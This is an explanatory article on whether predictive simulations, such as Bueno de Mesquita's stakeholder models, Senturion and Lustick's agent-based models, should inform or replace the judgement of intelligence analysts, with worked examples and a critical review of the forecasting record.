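# Predictive simulation and the judgement of intelligence analysts: whether models should inform or replace it

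## What do intelligence analysts do, and what does a predictive simulation offer them?

Intelligence analysts turn collected information, both secret and public, into assessments that a government can use to decide on foreign policy and defence. Part of their work is forecasting, such as whether a government will fall or how a leader will respond to new sanctions. A predictive simulation is a computer model that plays a political situation forward, often many times, to estimate what will happen. Intelligence agencies have tried such models since the 1980s. The people who build them usually say that the tools help analysts do more in the time they have and leave the judgement to humans. That claim is hard to assess without knowing what analysts do and how much of their work counts as judgement.

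### Readers and products

The US intelligence community is a federation of 18 organisations coordinated by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* lists the community's legally defined customers: the president, the National Security Council, the heads of executive departments and agencies, senior military commanders, and Congress. Some analysts work from a single kind of collection, such as intercepted signals, while all-source analysts draw on every kind, including satellite images, reports from human sources, newspapers and commercial databases.

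Much of what intelligence analysts write is short. Their best-known product is the President's Daily Brief, a set of brief assessments for the president, the vice president and a few senior officials. *Directorate of Analysis*, the web page of the CIA's analytic arm, also mentions memos that answer specific questions and a daily electronic review for a wider circle of officials. The page adds that the CIA does not make foreign policy.

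Most analysts hold an "account", a subject they are responsible for. It may be as broad as the Chinese Communist Party or as narrow as the daily life of one terrorist leader, according to the National Academies chapter *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (2019). Few analysts publish alone. A draft for the President's Daily Brief typically passes the analyst's supervisor, the head of the office, a chief editor and a senior reviewer, and analysts on related accounts also comment on it. An "analyst's forecast" is therefore often an organisation's forecast, and anyone comparing it with a computer model's should take that into account. Coordination between agencies has suffered lately. Officials told The Straits Times, for *'Little lily pads'* (2026), that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI group that combines the agencies' views. A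 CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully".

### The tasks inside "judgement"

In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as decision makers delegating their sensing and sense-making to a service that can look where they cannot. Sense-making involves at least five tasks, and a model that helps with one may be useless for another.

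Analysts start by framing questions about their account, the country or topic they cover, and if they ask the wrong ones they miss things. Their questions come from a theory, stated or not. Someone who believes a country is stable will read the morning's reports differently from a colleague who expects trouble. The National Academies illustrate this with an invented region. The leader of country Y, 20 years in power, faces elections. The analysts who follow him know that he wins through rewards, threats and low-level fraud, and that he stirs up hostility to country X when he needs votes. Software that tracks his speeches shows the expected spike in hostility to X, but also a smaller, unexpected rise in hostility to a little neighbour, B. The team may well keep to the explanation that experience supports. Meanwhile, a separate team that works on weapons smuggling has noticed arms shipments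 moving to new routes through B. Only someone who framed a question across both accounts would ask whether the two observations are related.

Analysts' second task is to weigh their sources. They ask whether a report is new, whether it contradicts last week's, and whether it is too good to be true. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, directs them to describe what affects a source's credibility, including its access, its motives and the chance of deliberate deception. Their third task is to explain who the actors are, what they want, and why they are doing this now. In *The Limits of Prediction*, the CIA analyst Bobby W. (2019) cites an older colleague's view that policymakers probably value this kind of analysis most, since many of them prefer to draw the final conclusions themselves.

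Analysts also make forecasts and give something close to advice. Policymakers ask how "they" would react to each option under consideration. Bobby W. reports that this question makes analysts uncomfortable, because they have learned to keep their work separate from policy, but Bobby W. thinks they should answer it anyway. The National Academies say an analyst may convey the risk and mention possible responses, but should leave the choice to someone else to avoid "usurping the decision maker's role."

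How useful a forecast can be depends on the problem. The National Academies borrow a distinction between puzzles, mysteries and complexities. A puzzle has an answer that already exists, such as the number of missiles at a base. The answer to a mystery depends on things that have not happened yet, so an analyst can offer at most a forecast, perhaps with scenarios. In a complexity, many actors respond to changing circumstances without following an established pattern. Predictive simulations are mostly tools for mysteries, though some of their builders hope to use them for complexities too.

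Directive 203 uses "judgment" more narrowly than everyday speech does, to mean a conclusion based on intelligence information, analysis and assumptions. It defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument. Analysts must state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is false. By the same rule, an analyst who bases a conclusion on a simulation would have to state the simulation's assumptions, which can number in the hundreds.

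### Probability in words and numbers

The CIA's Sherman Kent wrote the classic essay on how analysts should express uncertainty. Looking back, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, on an estimate about a possible Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia, Kent held that the drafters' duty was to decide how likely an attack was and then find language that conveyed exactly that. Directive 203 now fixes the language. Analysts choose one of two sets of terms:

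| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

A forecast of 60% is "likely", and one of 20% falls on the boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Confidence is a separate measure of how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst may think a coup unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one informant. To keep readers from confusing the two, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

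In practice, analysts apply the rule more loosely than it is written. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls the scale restrictive and cumbersome, and describes meetings where people argued over "likely" versus "very likely" when the customer would have been content with either. The directive still stands, and ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* reports that new guidance from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's analytic service, again directs analysts to follow it.

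Numbers matter here because nobody can check a vague forecast. The base rate is how often a given kind of event happens across comparable cases. If ruling parties like the one in country Y lose one election in ten (an invented figure), then 10% is a sensible starting point before looking at Y in particular. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, about one in five of them will happen.

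The Brier score puts a forecaster's record into one figure. Write *p* for the forecast probability, and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)², and the Brier score is the average over all forecasts. Lower is better. Say that one forecaster gives the ruling party in Y a 20% chance of losing its majority, another gives 60%, and the party keeps it. The first scores (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 and the second (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36. Had the party lost its majority, the scores would have been 0.64 and 0.16. (Some studies add up the squared gaps for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every figure.)

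The result of one election is weak evidence of who forecasts better. The party may have survived by luck, and the forecaster who gave 60% may have understood the danger better. Luck evens out over many forecasts, and a forecaster who believes the chance is *p* gets the best expected score by stating *p*, rather than shading it towards 50% to look cautious or towards 100% to look bold.

Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, which is usually too easy a benchmark. With a base rate of one in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every time will score about 0.09 (nine times 0.01 and once 0.81, divided by ten). That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which governments are in trouble, so an analyst or a model has to score below 0.09 to add anything.

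The official vocabulary makes such scoring less precise. "Likely" covers everything from 55% to 80%, so the scorer has to choose a probability on the analyst's behalf. If a "likely" event fails to happen, the score could be anything from 0.30 to 0.64, depending on that choice. Analysts also have little reason to mind this imprecision. Bobby W. writes that agencies promote people mostly for mastering the accepted procedures, not for having been right, and wants analysts to review their own accuracy and calibration, with consequences for their training and careers.

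Bobby W. otherwise makes only modest claims about forecasting. In that account, analysts do well when they extend present trends over a short period, which describes most of their forecasts. They do badly at predicting breaks with the past, and worse at predicting their timing. For example, they could warn that the Middle East was volatile, but not when a Tunisian street vendor's self-immolation would set off unrest across the region. A review panel that the CIA's director set up in 1983 had already attributed the worst errors to forecasts of a single outcome and a "prejudice toward continuity". One senior analyst told Bobby W. that even sitting in on a foreign government's cabinet meetings would not reveal what that government was going to do. Bobby W. expects computers to improve routine forecasts and produce more realistic scenarios, but not to overcome these limits. That last claim relies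 on a 2017 article about predicting armed conflict, and it predates the language models that now make forecasts directly, so it is better treated as a hypothesis that Brier scores can test.

### Simulations, statistical models and games

People use "simulation" to mean several things, and what an analyst can learn from the result depends on which one is meant. The election in country Y again serves as an example.

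A statistical model starts from past cases. Its builder collects elections under long-serving rulers, records economic growth, protests and other factors for each, estimates how these correlated with defeat, and uses the estimates to calculate a probability for Y. The model doesn't simulate anyone's actions. The method needs many comparable cases, but few exist for many intelligence questions.

A predictive simulation contains actors and rules for how they behave. In a stakeholder model, the actors are players such as the leader, the army and the opposition, each rated on what it wants and how much influence it has. In an agent-based model, they may be thousands of simulated citizens. To forecast an election, the computer applies the rules step by step until the election is over, then starts again with slightly different inputs. If the ruling party loses its majority in 600 runs out of 1,000,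 the forecast is a 60% chance of that result. A simulation can therefore address a situation without close precedent. But the 60% describes the model's runs, and it is a good estimate for the real election only so far as the rules and ratings resemble the people they represent.

In a role-playing game, experts and officials play the leader, the opposition and country X, and umpires decide what follows from each move. Each session produces one sequence of events, and the players have to set aside time again for another.

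The best-known statement in the CIA's journal that simulations "are not predictive" concerns this last kind. Hanig and Henshaw (2007), in *To Improve Analytical Insight*, proposed a national centre where analysts from all the agencies would play through geopolitical crises. They argued that structured analytic techniques, the set procedures meant to expose an analyst's assumptions (by listing and testing rival hypotheses, for instance), are often poorly used. Many analysts carry them out alone, as mental exercises, and those who need them most use them badly or not at all. A game is harder to fake because analysts play under social pressure, in front of colleagues and observers who can see which assumptions drive their moves. It also lets them do their slow thinking before a crisis, while there is still time.

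This argument for simulation as a way of exploring is persuasive for staged games. One play-through cannot yield a probability, and the umpires' skill shapes the outcome, as Hanig and Henshaw acknowledge. The argument applies only partly to computer models. Building one does force people to write down their assumptions, which is much of the benefit Hanig and Henshaw wanted. But an output of "60%" is a forecast, whatever the model's builders call it, and can be scored like any other. Even the essay blurs the distinction between exploring and forecasting, since the reports that the centre would write after each game might include "strategic projections".

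### Three relations between model and analyst

An analyst's forecast can relate to a model's in three ways. Suppose the analyst's forecast is 20% and the model's is 60%.

In the first, the model *informs* the analyst, who considers where the 60% comes from and then writes down whatever number seems right, which could be 20% again. In the second, a rule *combines* the two forecasts. A plain average gives 40%, which the analyst cannot then adjust. In the third, the model *replaces* the analyst's forecast, and the reader gets 60%.

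*The Analytic Edge* (2020), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects analysts to test their conclusions against machine results and, as trust in the algorithms grows, to draw new insights from those results. It considers the agencies' record on long-range political and economic forecasting mixed, and says that advanced tools working on public information could "supplement or even substitute for" all-source analysts in that area. Such tools would replace only the forecast, because someone would still have to choose the question, judge the sources behind the model's inputs and explain the answer to a policymaker.

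Toolmakers who promise to leave the judgement to people are describing the first relation, in which the model informs the analyst. This is the most comfortable of the three for an agency, and it keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the output before anyone uses it. The reviewer may still miss a bad number, since people sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice when they had the means to know better, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Informing is also the hardest relation to evaluate. Evaluators can recompute an average or score a model's forecast, but they cannot tell how far a model moved an analyst unless the analyst wrote down a number before seeing the model's.

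## How does a stakeholder model turn experts' ratings into a forecast?

A stakeholder model forecasts a policy decision from three numbers for each person or group with a say in it: the outcome they are pressing for, how much influence they have, and how much they care. Experts on the country or problem use their judgement to estimate these numbers, and a computer then simulates the bargaining to produce the forecast.

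The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita of New York University built the best-known model of this kind, the expected utility model, in the early 1980s. The CIA used a version called Policon and a related tool called Factions. In 2002 the National Defense University, a Pentagon college in Washington, began testing a descendant called Senturion. Abdollahian, Baranick and colleagues (2006) write in *Senturion* that the older tools focused mainly on how much support each policy could gather, whereas Senturion tracks how the actors' positions shift over time.

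### Rating the actors

A stakeholder model starts with an issue whose possible outcomes can be placed on a numerical scale. Suppose that the election in the invented country Y is over, and its government must decide how far to reopen the border with country X. Zero means the border stays shut and 100 means it opens fully. Experts list everyone who can affect the decision and give each one three ratings.

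Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, defines the ratings. *Position* is the stance an actor currently takes in the bargaining, which may differ from what it privately wants. *Influence* is how far it could persuade the others if everyone tried as hard as they could. *Salience* is how much it cares about this issue compared with the other issues it faces. Influence multiplied by salience gives the weight the actor actually exerts.

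| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 80 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Army | 30 | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| Business owners | 60 | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Nationalist party | 10 | 40 | 80% | 32 |

The president is the strongest actor but has a budget crisis to deal with, so the army carries more weight on the border.

How the experts arrive at such numbers matters a great deal. Researchers call the structured questioning of experts "elicitation". Scholz, Calbert and Smith, Australian defence scientists who tried to rebuild Bueno de Mesquita's model from his publications, report in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* that he has not described his own elicitation method in the open literature.

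### The first estimate

The weighted median is the position at which the actors' weights, added in order of position, first reach half the total. The weights here total 184, so half is 92. The nationalists, at 10, contribute 32, and the army, at 30, brings the sum to 104. The weighted median is 30, a border that stays mostly shut. This is an appealing forecast because 30 would beat any other position in a two-way vote if each actor backed the nearer option and cast votes equal to its weight.

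The weighted mean is the sum of each position times its weight, divided by the total weight. It comes to 8,280 / 184 = 45.

Suppose the expert on Y's presidency raises the president's salience from 50% to 90%. The president's weight becomes 90, the total becomes 224, and the halfway point moves to 112. The weighted median jumps to 60, a mostly open border, while the mean rises only to 51. The median does not move until the president's salience passes 74%, and then it moves 30 points at once. An expert wavering between 70% and 80% would therefore be deciding which median the model produces, probably without knowing it.

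A small change in one rating can also shift the weighted median when the ratings are real. One of Bueno de Mesquita's published examples concerns how many years the European Community would wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Four member states wanted 4 years, three wanted 7 and three wanted 10. The ratings that Scholz and colleagues reprint give a weighted median of 7 years. If Britain's salience had been 94 instead of 90, the median would have been 10.

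### Challenge and concession

The median is only the starting point. In the simulation each actor considers every other actor and works out whether it would gain by pressing that actor to adopt its own position. The reconstruction by Scholz and colleagues makes it possible to follow one such calculation, between Y's president and army. (The version here leaves out an adjustment for risk and assumes that an actor nobody challenges stays put.)

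First comes the chance of winning, which depends on third parties. The president and the army are 50 points apart. The business owners are 20 points from the president and 30 from the army, so they lean slightly towards the president. The nationalists lean heavily towards the army. Each actor's support is its weight times the strength of its preference:

- for the president, 50 × 50 from the president and 30 × 10 from business, or 2,800
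- for the army, 72 × 50 from the army and 32 × 50 from the nationalists, or 5,200

The president's chance is 2,800 out of 8,000, or 35%.

Next comes the expected gain. The model uses salience as the probability that a challenged actor will resist. If the president challenges the army, there is a 10% chance that the army lets it pass and the president gains the full 50 points. Otherwise they fight it out, and the president wins 50 points with probability 0.35 or loses 50 with probability 0.65:

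0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (0.35 × 50 − 0.65 × 50) = −8.5

The army does the same sum. Its target is distracted and resists only half the time:

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (0.65 × 50 − 0.35 × 50) = +32.5

Both calculations put the army ahead, so the president makes a concession. To find its size, the model multiplies the distance between their positions by the ratio of the president's expected loss to the army's expected gain, which gives 50 × 8.5 / 32.5, or about 13 points. The president's position falls from 80 to 67. If the president's expected loss had been larger than the army's expected gain, the president would have had to move all the way to the army's position of 30. If both sides expect to gain, the model forecasts a confrontation, and if neither does, nothing happens.

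With the president's salience at 90%, the president's chance of winning rises to 48%. The expected gains become +3.2 for the president and +6.8 for the army. Because both are now positive, the forecast changes from a modest concession to a clash. The same change in one rating also moved the median.

The full program repeats this for every ordered pair of actors, which means 12 calculations for four actors and 90 for ten, and it runs the whole set twice. The first pass estimates each actor's willingness to take risks. If rivals would gain little by challenging an actor, the model treats that actor as cautious, on the assumption that it has chosen a safe position. The second pass uses these estimates to adjust how each actor values winning and losing, so two rivals can judge the same contest differently. An actor who then faces several equally enforceable demands accepts the one that requires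 the smallest move. The program updates every actor's position, finds the new median, and begins another round.

### Knowing when to stop

Senturion's rounds end when the stakeholders see no further gain in talking. Abdollahian and colleagues read the result as consensus if most of the weight has gathered around one position by then, and as conflict if it has not. In a newer model of his own, Bueno de Mesquita stops the rounds when the players' combined payoff would fall in the next one. He calls such rules arbitrary and leaves it to others to test how much they affect the forecasts.

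A stakeholder model uses the experts' ratings to simulate rounds of bargaining, and its forecast may depend a good deal on the round at which the user chooses to stop. In the car emissions case, Bueno de Mesquita's published forecast was a delay of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments were willing to negotiate a little longer. The actual delay was 8.83 years. A weighted mean of the same ratings gives 7.4 years, so in this case the simulated bargaining improved on simple averaging. But when Scholz and colleagues ran their reconstruction of the model, the median was 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after each of the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. They found no reason in the algorithm why the forecast should ever settle.

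They also found the results sensitive to the assumed chance that an unchallenged actor stays where it is. Bueno de Mesquita's papers set this at 1 in one place and 0.5 in another, and switching between the two changed which countries could expect to gain from a confrontation. For the emissions case, their version matched his published graphs only in which quadrant each country fell, and it failed altogether on an example from 1997. They concluded that it was too early to build the model into other software.

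Some of these faults may come from the reconstruction. Bueno de Mesquita has not released the original code, because a former company of his owns it, but he says his papers contain enough of the mathematics for others to build a close version. The Australians did so, but their version still allowed a two-year swing in an eight-year forecast.

### The CIA's record

Most of what outsiders know about Policon's performance comes originally from Stanley Feder, a CIA political analyst who described it in the agency's in-house journal in 1987. *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) reports that Feder tested one such model more than 1,200 times and found it accurate 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita's other 2011 article gives the number of cases Feder evaluated as more than 1,700, without explaining the difference.

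Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out that Feder had reported the same 90% figure for the analysts, which would mean the model added nothing. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out the more important result. Feder counted a forecast as "on target" if it was close to what happened and as a "bull's eye" if it was exactly right. The model and the analysts who supplied its ratings were on target equally often, but the model hit the bull's eye about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts. Feder also found that the model was right when the two disagreed.

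Bueno de Mesquita himself concedes that the meaning of the 90% is "not as clear" as he would like, since most of the published assessments do not explain how they defined accuracy. The two-to-one ratio may also partly reflect how analysts write. An analyst who writes that the government will probably ease restrictions somewhat cannot score a bull's eye, however well the analyst understands the country, because that takes a specific forecast, such as 60 on a scale. In *The New Nostradamus*, a magazine profile of Bueno de Mesquita, Feder remarked that the agency's analyses, even when right, were vague beside the model's forecasts. In a fairer test, analysts would have marked a point on the same scale before they saw the model's answer.

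Feder was also a user of these tools rather than an outside auditor. He wrote of governments whose collapse "we foresaw" with their help.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for a long study of how badly experts forecast, raised a different doubt, that a 90% hit rate is no achievement when the predictions are easy, such as that it will not rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita answers with a list of questions on which the models were used. They include whether opponents could bring down the Italian government over wage indexing, who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, whether China would face serious instability in 1989, and whether the Soviet coup would succeed. None of these had an obvious answer. But a sample of hard questions does not show how hard the other thousand were, and the CIA has declassified the questions on the list without the dates it asked them. The dates matter because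 unrest in China was harder to forecast in 1988 than in May 1989.

In a public records request titled *Computer Simulations in World Politics*, McKelvey asked the CIA for the code, manuals and studies of Policon and Factions. A response was due in November 2021, but the request's page still lists it as awaiting one.

Bueno de Mesquita's better evidence is the hundreds of forecasts that he and others published in journals, or had accepted, before the outcome. In 1984 he wrote that the struggle for power in Iran would be between Khamenei and Rafsanjani, with a slight advantage to Khamenei. Five years later Khamenei became Supreme Leader and Rafsanjani president. Two other political scientists, James Ray and Bruce Russett, reviewed the published forecasts in 1996 and reported reliability similar to what Feder had found. Anyone can check this record, which makes it stronger evidence than the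 classified one, but hit rates still depend on which issues the modellers chose to write about.

### Senturion's three cases

Abdollahian and colleagues list their forecasts next to what happened, so readers can check the scoring. They did the scoring themselves, and two of the four authors were executives of Sentia Group, the company that made the software. However, they report that the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Secretary of Defense both assessed the Iraq work favourably.

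The first case was Iraq after the American invasion of 2003. Experts from the Brookings Institution, the RAND Corporation and the National Defense University supplied unclassified ratings. The simulation predicted that Saddam Hussein's regime would fall quickly but that his security forces would form the core of a violent resistance with growing support. It also predicted that Sunni and Shia groups would cooperate against the Americans, that Ahmed Chalabi, the exile Washington had sponsored, would not remain an ally, and that capturing Saddam would change little. These forecasts were specific, often unwelcome, and largely right. Abdollahian and colleagues write that they forecast the Sunni–Shia cooperation months before the war, but in their timeline all four sets of forecasts come after it began.

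They also admit that the model clearly failed on Europe, overestimating how willing its governments were to help. They attribute this to having entered France and Germany as single actors, which left out the domestic politics that constrained their leaders. The experts, who knew Iraq well, had given the model detailed input on Iraq but only crude input on Europe, and its forecasts were good on Iraq and bad on Europe as a result.

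For the Iraqi election of January 2005, the team collected ratings by the end of December and listed nine predictions. Seven fit the events reasonably well, including the forecasts that insurgents would keep attacking, that Kurds would strongly support the vote, and that tension between Kurds and Shia would stay high. Someone who assumed that December's situation would last another month would have got most of these right too. Of the other two, the team records the World Bank and IMF's behaviour as "unclear" and Russia's as ambiguous. The scoring could also be generous. The model predicted that Sunni tribal elders would stay neutral, and the team counted it as a success when Sunnis disproportionately stayed at home, although that could equally be a sign of hostility.

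The same study offered advice on troop numbers. It estimated that a 25% increase in coalition strength would have won over neutral Iraqis, a 50% increase would also have won over some opponents, and an increase of 75% to 100% would have achieved less than the 50% increase. Nobody can check these results, because nobody tried any of the options.

The third case concerned who would lead the Palestinians after Yasser Arafat. The simulation ran for eight rounds, which the team equated with 10 to 14 weeks, and ended with every faction accepting Mahmoud Abbas in return for some sharing of power. Abbas did win broad backing within weeks. The model did not predict that Marwan Barghouti, an imprisoned rival, would oppose Abbas. Barghouti endorsed him, then entered the race, then withdrew. Abdollahian and colleagues call the predictions "uniformly accurate", but their table of results has no separate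 entry for Hamas, which accepted Abbas in the third round of the simulation. They also date the ratings to 2 November 2004, "immediately following" Arafat's death, but he died on 11 November.

The Iraq forecasts of 2003 are the strongest of the three sets because many people disagreed with them at the time. None of the sets included probabilities, which rules out Brier scores, and no analyst answered the same questions for comparison.

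### Does a weighted average do as well?

Tetlock's most serious objection was that beating individual experts is easy, because averaging their views is usually enough. The model's elaborate bargaining stage might therefore add nothing to the averaging it does at the start. European Union decisions allow a test, because researchers have collected expert ratings for many of them and the outcomes are public.

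A comparison in 1994 favoured Bueno de Mesquita's model, but the model did much less well in a larger one that Robert Thomson and colleagues published in 2006. There, the political scientist Christopher Achen found that a weighted mean of the opening positions did as well as or better than any of the complicated models. This was embarrassing for the whole field, because anyone can calculate a weighted mean by hand.

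Bueno de Mesquita replies that the EU is the wrong place to test his model, because the model describes people who can threaten and coerce one another, while EU governments meet year after year, trade votes and prefer to agree. He had already raised the difference between repeated and one-off bargaining in *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, an earlier response to such comparisons. He then built a new model with a fourth rating, flexibility, which runs from 0 for an actor who will never compromise to 100 for one who will accept any deal. Its actors are also unsure whether a rival is a hawk or a dove and whether it would retaliate, and they revise their beliefs over successive rounds.

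Bueno de Mesquita tested the new model on decisions the EU had already taken. The table gives the average error on a scale of 0 to 100, with the median error in brackets.

| EU issues | Weighted mean | Weighted median | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 issues with flexibility ratings | 11.8 (12.5) | 29.4 (20.0) | 8.9 (7.7) |
| 37 issues with no earlier policy to fall back on | 19.4 (8.6) | 19.8 (5.0) | 16.9 (8.2) |
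| 162 issues | 22.5 (14.4) | 28.2 (20.0) | 22.8 (12.7) |

The new model performs best on the nine issues. On the 37 issues he chose as closest to real conflict, it has the lowest average error, but the weighted median has the lowest median error. On the full set, the new model performs as well as the weighted mean.

Bueno de Mesquita reports that the older model, on which the CIA's record is based, had an average error of 21.5 on the nine issues. That is nearly twice the error of the weighted mean.

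The new model's lead on the nine issues also depends on the flexibility ratings. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced them with 50 for everyone, the model's average error rose from 8.9 to 21.9, well above the weighted mean's. He concludes that this fourth rating carries a lot of information, and argues that the model was at a disadvantage on the larger sets, which lacked it. He may be right, but the median error rose only from 7.7 to 10.1, which suggests that a few very large errors account for most of the increase in the average. Nine issues are too few to tell us much about how often such errors occur.

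He also compared the model with the simplest benchmark, a forecast that nothing changes. Using only data from 1980, the model forecast how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year to 2008. In the 1980s "no change" did much better, with an average error of 8 points against the model's 16. The model did better in the 1990s, with an average error of 20 points against 26, and after 2000, with 19 against 29. This is interesting because analysts find breaks with the past hardest to forecast. But he ran the test around 2010, already knowing that the Cold War had ended and that many dictatorships had gone with it. He also used crude data on each country's economy and regime instead of expert ratings, so the test provides little evidence about what experts contribute.

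Feder's figures for the CIA's own cases, as Bueno de Mesquita reports them, include no comparison with a weighted average of the same ratings. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much the simulated bargaining adds to asking several knowledgeable people precise questions and averaging their answers.

### How a model can beat the people who feed it

Bueno de Mesquita explains how a forecast made entirely from experts' opinions could be better than the experts' own by separating knowledge from prediction. A specialist on Iran knows who matters there and what they want, but isn't trained to work out how a dozen such people will affect one another. During the Cold War, he notes, liberals and conservatives knew the same facts about nuclear arsenals but drew opposite conclusions, largely in line with their politics. The model therefore relies on experts to identify who matters and what they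 want, and applies one rule to predict how those people will affect one another.

The arithmetic partly supports him. Ten actors make 90 directed pairs, each with third parties to consider, and the calculations are repeated every round, which is too much for anyone to do in their head. Feder added that the way analysts supplied the data helped them avoid familiar traps, such as expecting the future to resemble the past. An analyst who believes that a government is safe may still rate its rivals honestly, one at a time, and be surprised by the combined result.

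Another explanation for the improvement is that independent errors partly cancel when several experts' ratings go into one calculation. This happens in a weighted mean as much as in a simulation. The EU results suggest that it accounts for much of the improvement in cooperative settings, and the car emissions case shows that the bargaining rounds can sometimes improve the forecast further.

None of this protects the forecast from a mistake that all the experts make, such as overlooking a faction. Abdollahian and colleagues say that Senturion's forecasts are useful for only about two years, because by then some outside shock will probably have changed the list of actors.

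### What the assumptions leave out

Games of this kind require at least some important information to be common knowledge, meaning that every player knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In the new model, Bueno de Mesquita treats all the ratings as common knowledge, so the actors all know a rival's position, influence and salience, though they may be unsure whether it is a hawk. In the older model, as the Australians reconstructed it, two actors disagree about a contest only because they differ in their appetite for risk.

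Real leaders are often wrong about basic facts. A president may not know that the army has already switched sides, and a conspirator's influence may depend on nobody having noticed it. An analyst can change the ratings to represent such a case and rerun the model, but only if they already suspect the secret. Deception can also distort the position rating, because experts rate the stance an actor has stated or the one they infer, and a bluffing actor has chosen that stance to mislead.

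The other large assumption is that the actors play skilfully and without emotion. Tetlock used a newspaper contest to illustrate the problem. Readers had to guess two-thirds of the average guess, between 0 and 100. Perfectly rational players who expect everyone else to be perfectly rational will all say 0. The right answer turned out to be about 18, because most people reason only a few steps ahead. Bueno de Mesquita objects that the contestants were really competing for a share in a prize, which changes the best guess, and that people think harder when the stakes are high. His first point is ingenious, but the forecaster still has to work out which game the players believe they are in. The second is plausible for a head of state, though high stakes also bring fear and exhaustion.

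Bueno de Mesquita says the method suits negotiations in which somebody could use pressure or force, but not outcomes that markets decide or long partnerships built on exchanging favours. Since nobody is cold and calculating all the time, he advises treating the model's result as one of several inputs, alongside history, psychology and knowledge of the culture.

### Why analysts seldom used it

Feder thought the tools were useful for more than forecasting. If the simulated outcome was far from a head of government's position, that leader was vulnerable. If small changes in one rating altered the result, as with the president's salience in country Y, the analyst knew to watch that factor. Even so, the models never became routine at the agency.

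His explanation, which Bueno de Mesquita quotes, was the agency's culture. The CIA thought of an analyst as someone who writes reports, often by evaluating and summarising available information. People who used models and numbers were "methodologists", a different kind of employee. A specialist on Italy could therefore regard Policon as somebody else's job. The promotion incentives that Bobby W. later described would have encouraged the same attitude.

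Culture probably does not fully explain analysts' reluctance to use the model. Country specialists had to reduce their knowledge to a column of numbers and then accept an answer that might contradict their own, from a calculation few of them could follow. Feder's figures suggested that they should accept it, but those figures came from one of the tool's advocates, and an analyst who wanted to know what counted as a bull's eye had reasonable grounds for hesitating.

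## How do simulated societies and simulated leaders produce forecasts?

A stakeholder model forecasts one decision at a time, and somebody has to list the players before it can run, so it is poorly suited to events that nobody is negotiating over, such as a street movement that brings down a government. An agent-based model simulates a population instead, and a coup or an uprising can arise from how thousands of simulated people react to one another. More recently, researchers have used language models to simulate leaders without hand-written rules of behaviour.

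### Filling a virtual country

Ian Lustick, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has built artificial countries for US government clients since about 2001. His firm, Lustick Consulting, has a platform called V-SAFT. In *Virtual Strategic Analysis and Forecasting Tool (V-SAFT)* (2011), which announced a contract with the Office of Naval Research, the firm promised commanders a way to estimate the chance of rare events that would matter a great deal.

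An agent in such a model represents a small part of the population in a particular place. It has several identities and acts on one at a time. A Pakistani agent might be a Sunni Muslim, a Punjabi and a soldier, and might act as a soldier in quiet years and as a Punjabi when the state is in trouble. The model forecasts how many agents will be acting on each identity at a later date, and therefore whether the groups in power will still have supporters.

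Lustick (2016), in *Computer Assisted Agent-Based Modeling for Intelligence Purposes*, describes how his team built a model of Syria and Iraq from population estimates, links among elites, and Wikipedia's maps of which group controlled which territory. The model had about 5,200 agents and 53 identities, spread over five zones with separate political hierarchies.

Expert knowledge is used mostly at this stage, to decide which identities exist and who holds them. A mistake here is hard to recover from. If nobody gives the people of a province a shared regional identity, the simulation will never show that province seceding, however many times it is run.

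### From one agent to a thousand futures

The rules that make agents change can be very simple. In an invented example for country Y, one agent is a northern market town that is acting as a supporter of the ruling party but also has a northern identity. At each step, the model counts how many of the town's eight neighbours are acting on each identity, then raises or lowers the party's count by one according to the national mood. If the northern identity leads by at least two, the town switches to it.

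Three of a town's neighbours support the party and five are acting as northerners. The national mood favours the party, which adds a point and makes the count 4 against 5, so the town stays loyal. Then a random event, such as a corruption scandal, turns the bonus into a penalty. The count is now 2 against 5, and the town switches. At the next step each of its neighbours counts one more northerner, and some of them may switch too. The change can spread across the region if most towns have a northern identity they can switch to, but it dies out if few do. The north therefore rebels in some runs, even though the model has no rule that makes it rebel.

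Lustick analysed hundreds or thousands of futures generated by his model, Virtual Pakistan, each with its own random events. In a few of them Punjab, the country's core, broke away. This happened more often when believers in a strong state governed together with Islamists. In the chapter *Deploying Constructivism for the Analysis of Rare Events*, Lustick explains that he needed a simulation because secession is rare, secession by the centre of a country is rarer still, and experts had found it difficult to say how likely it was in Pakistan.

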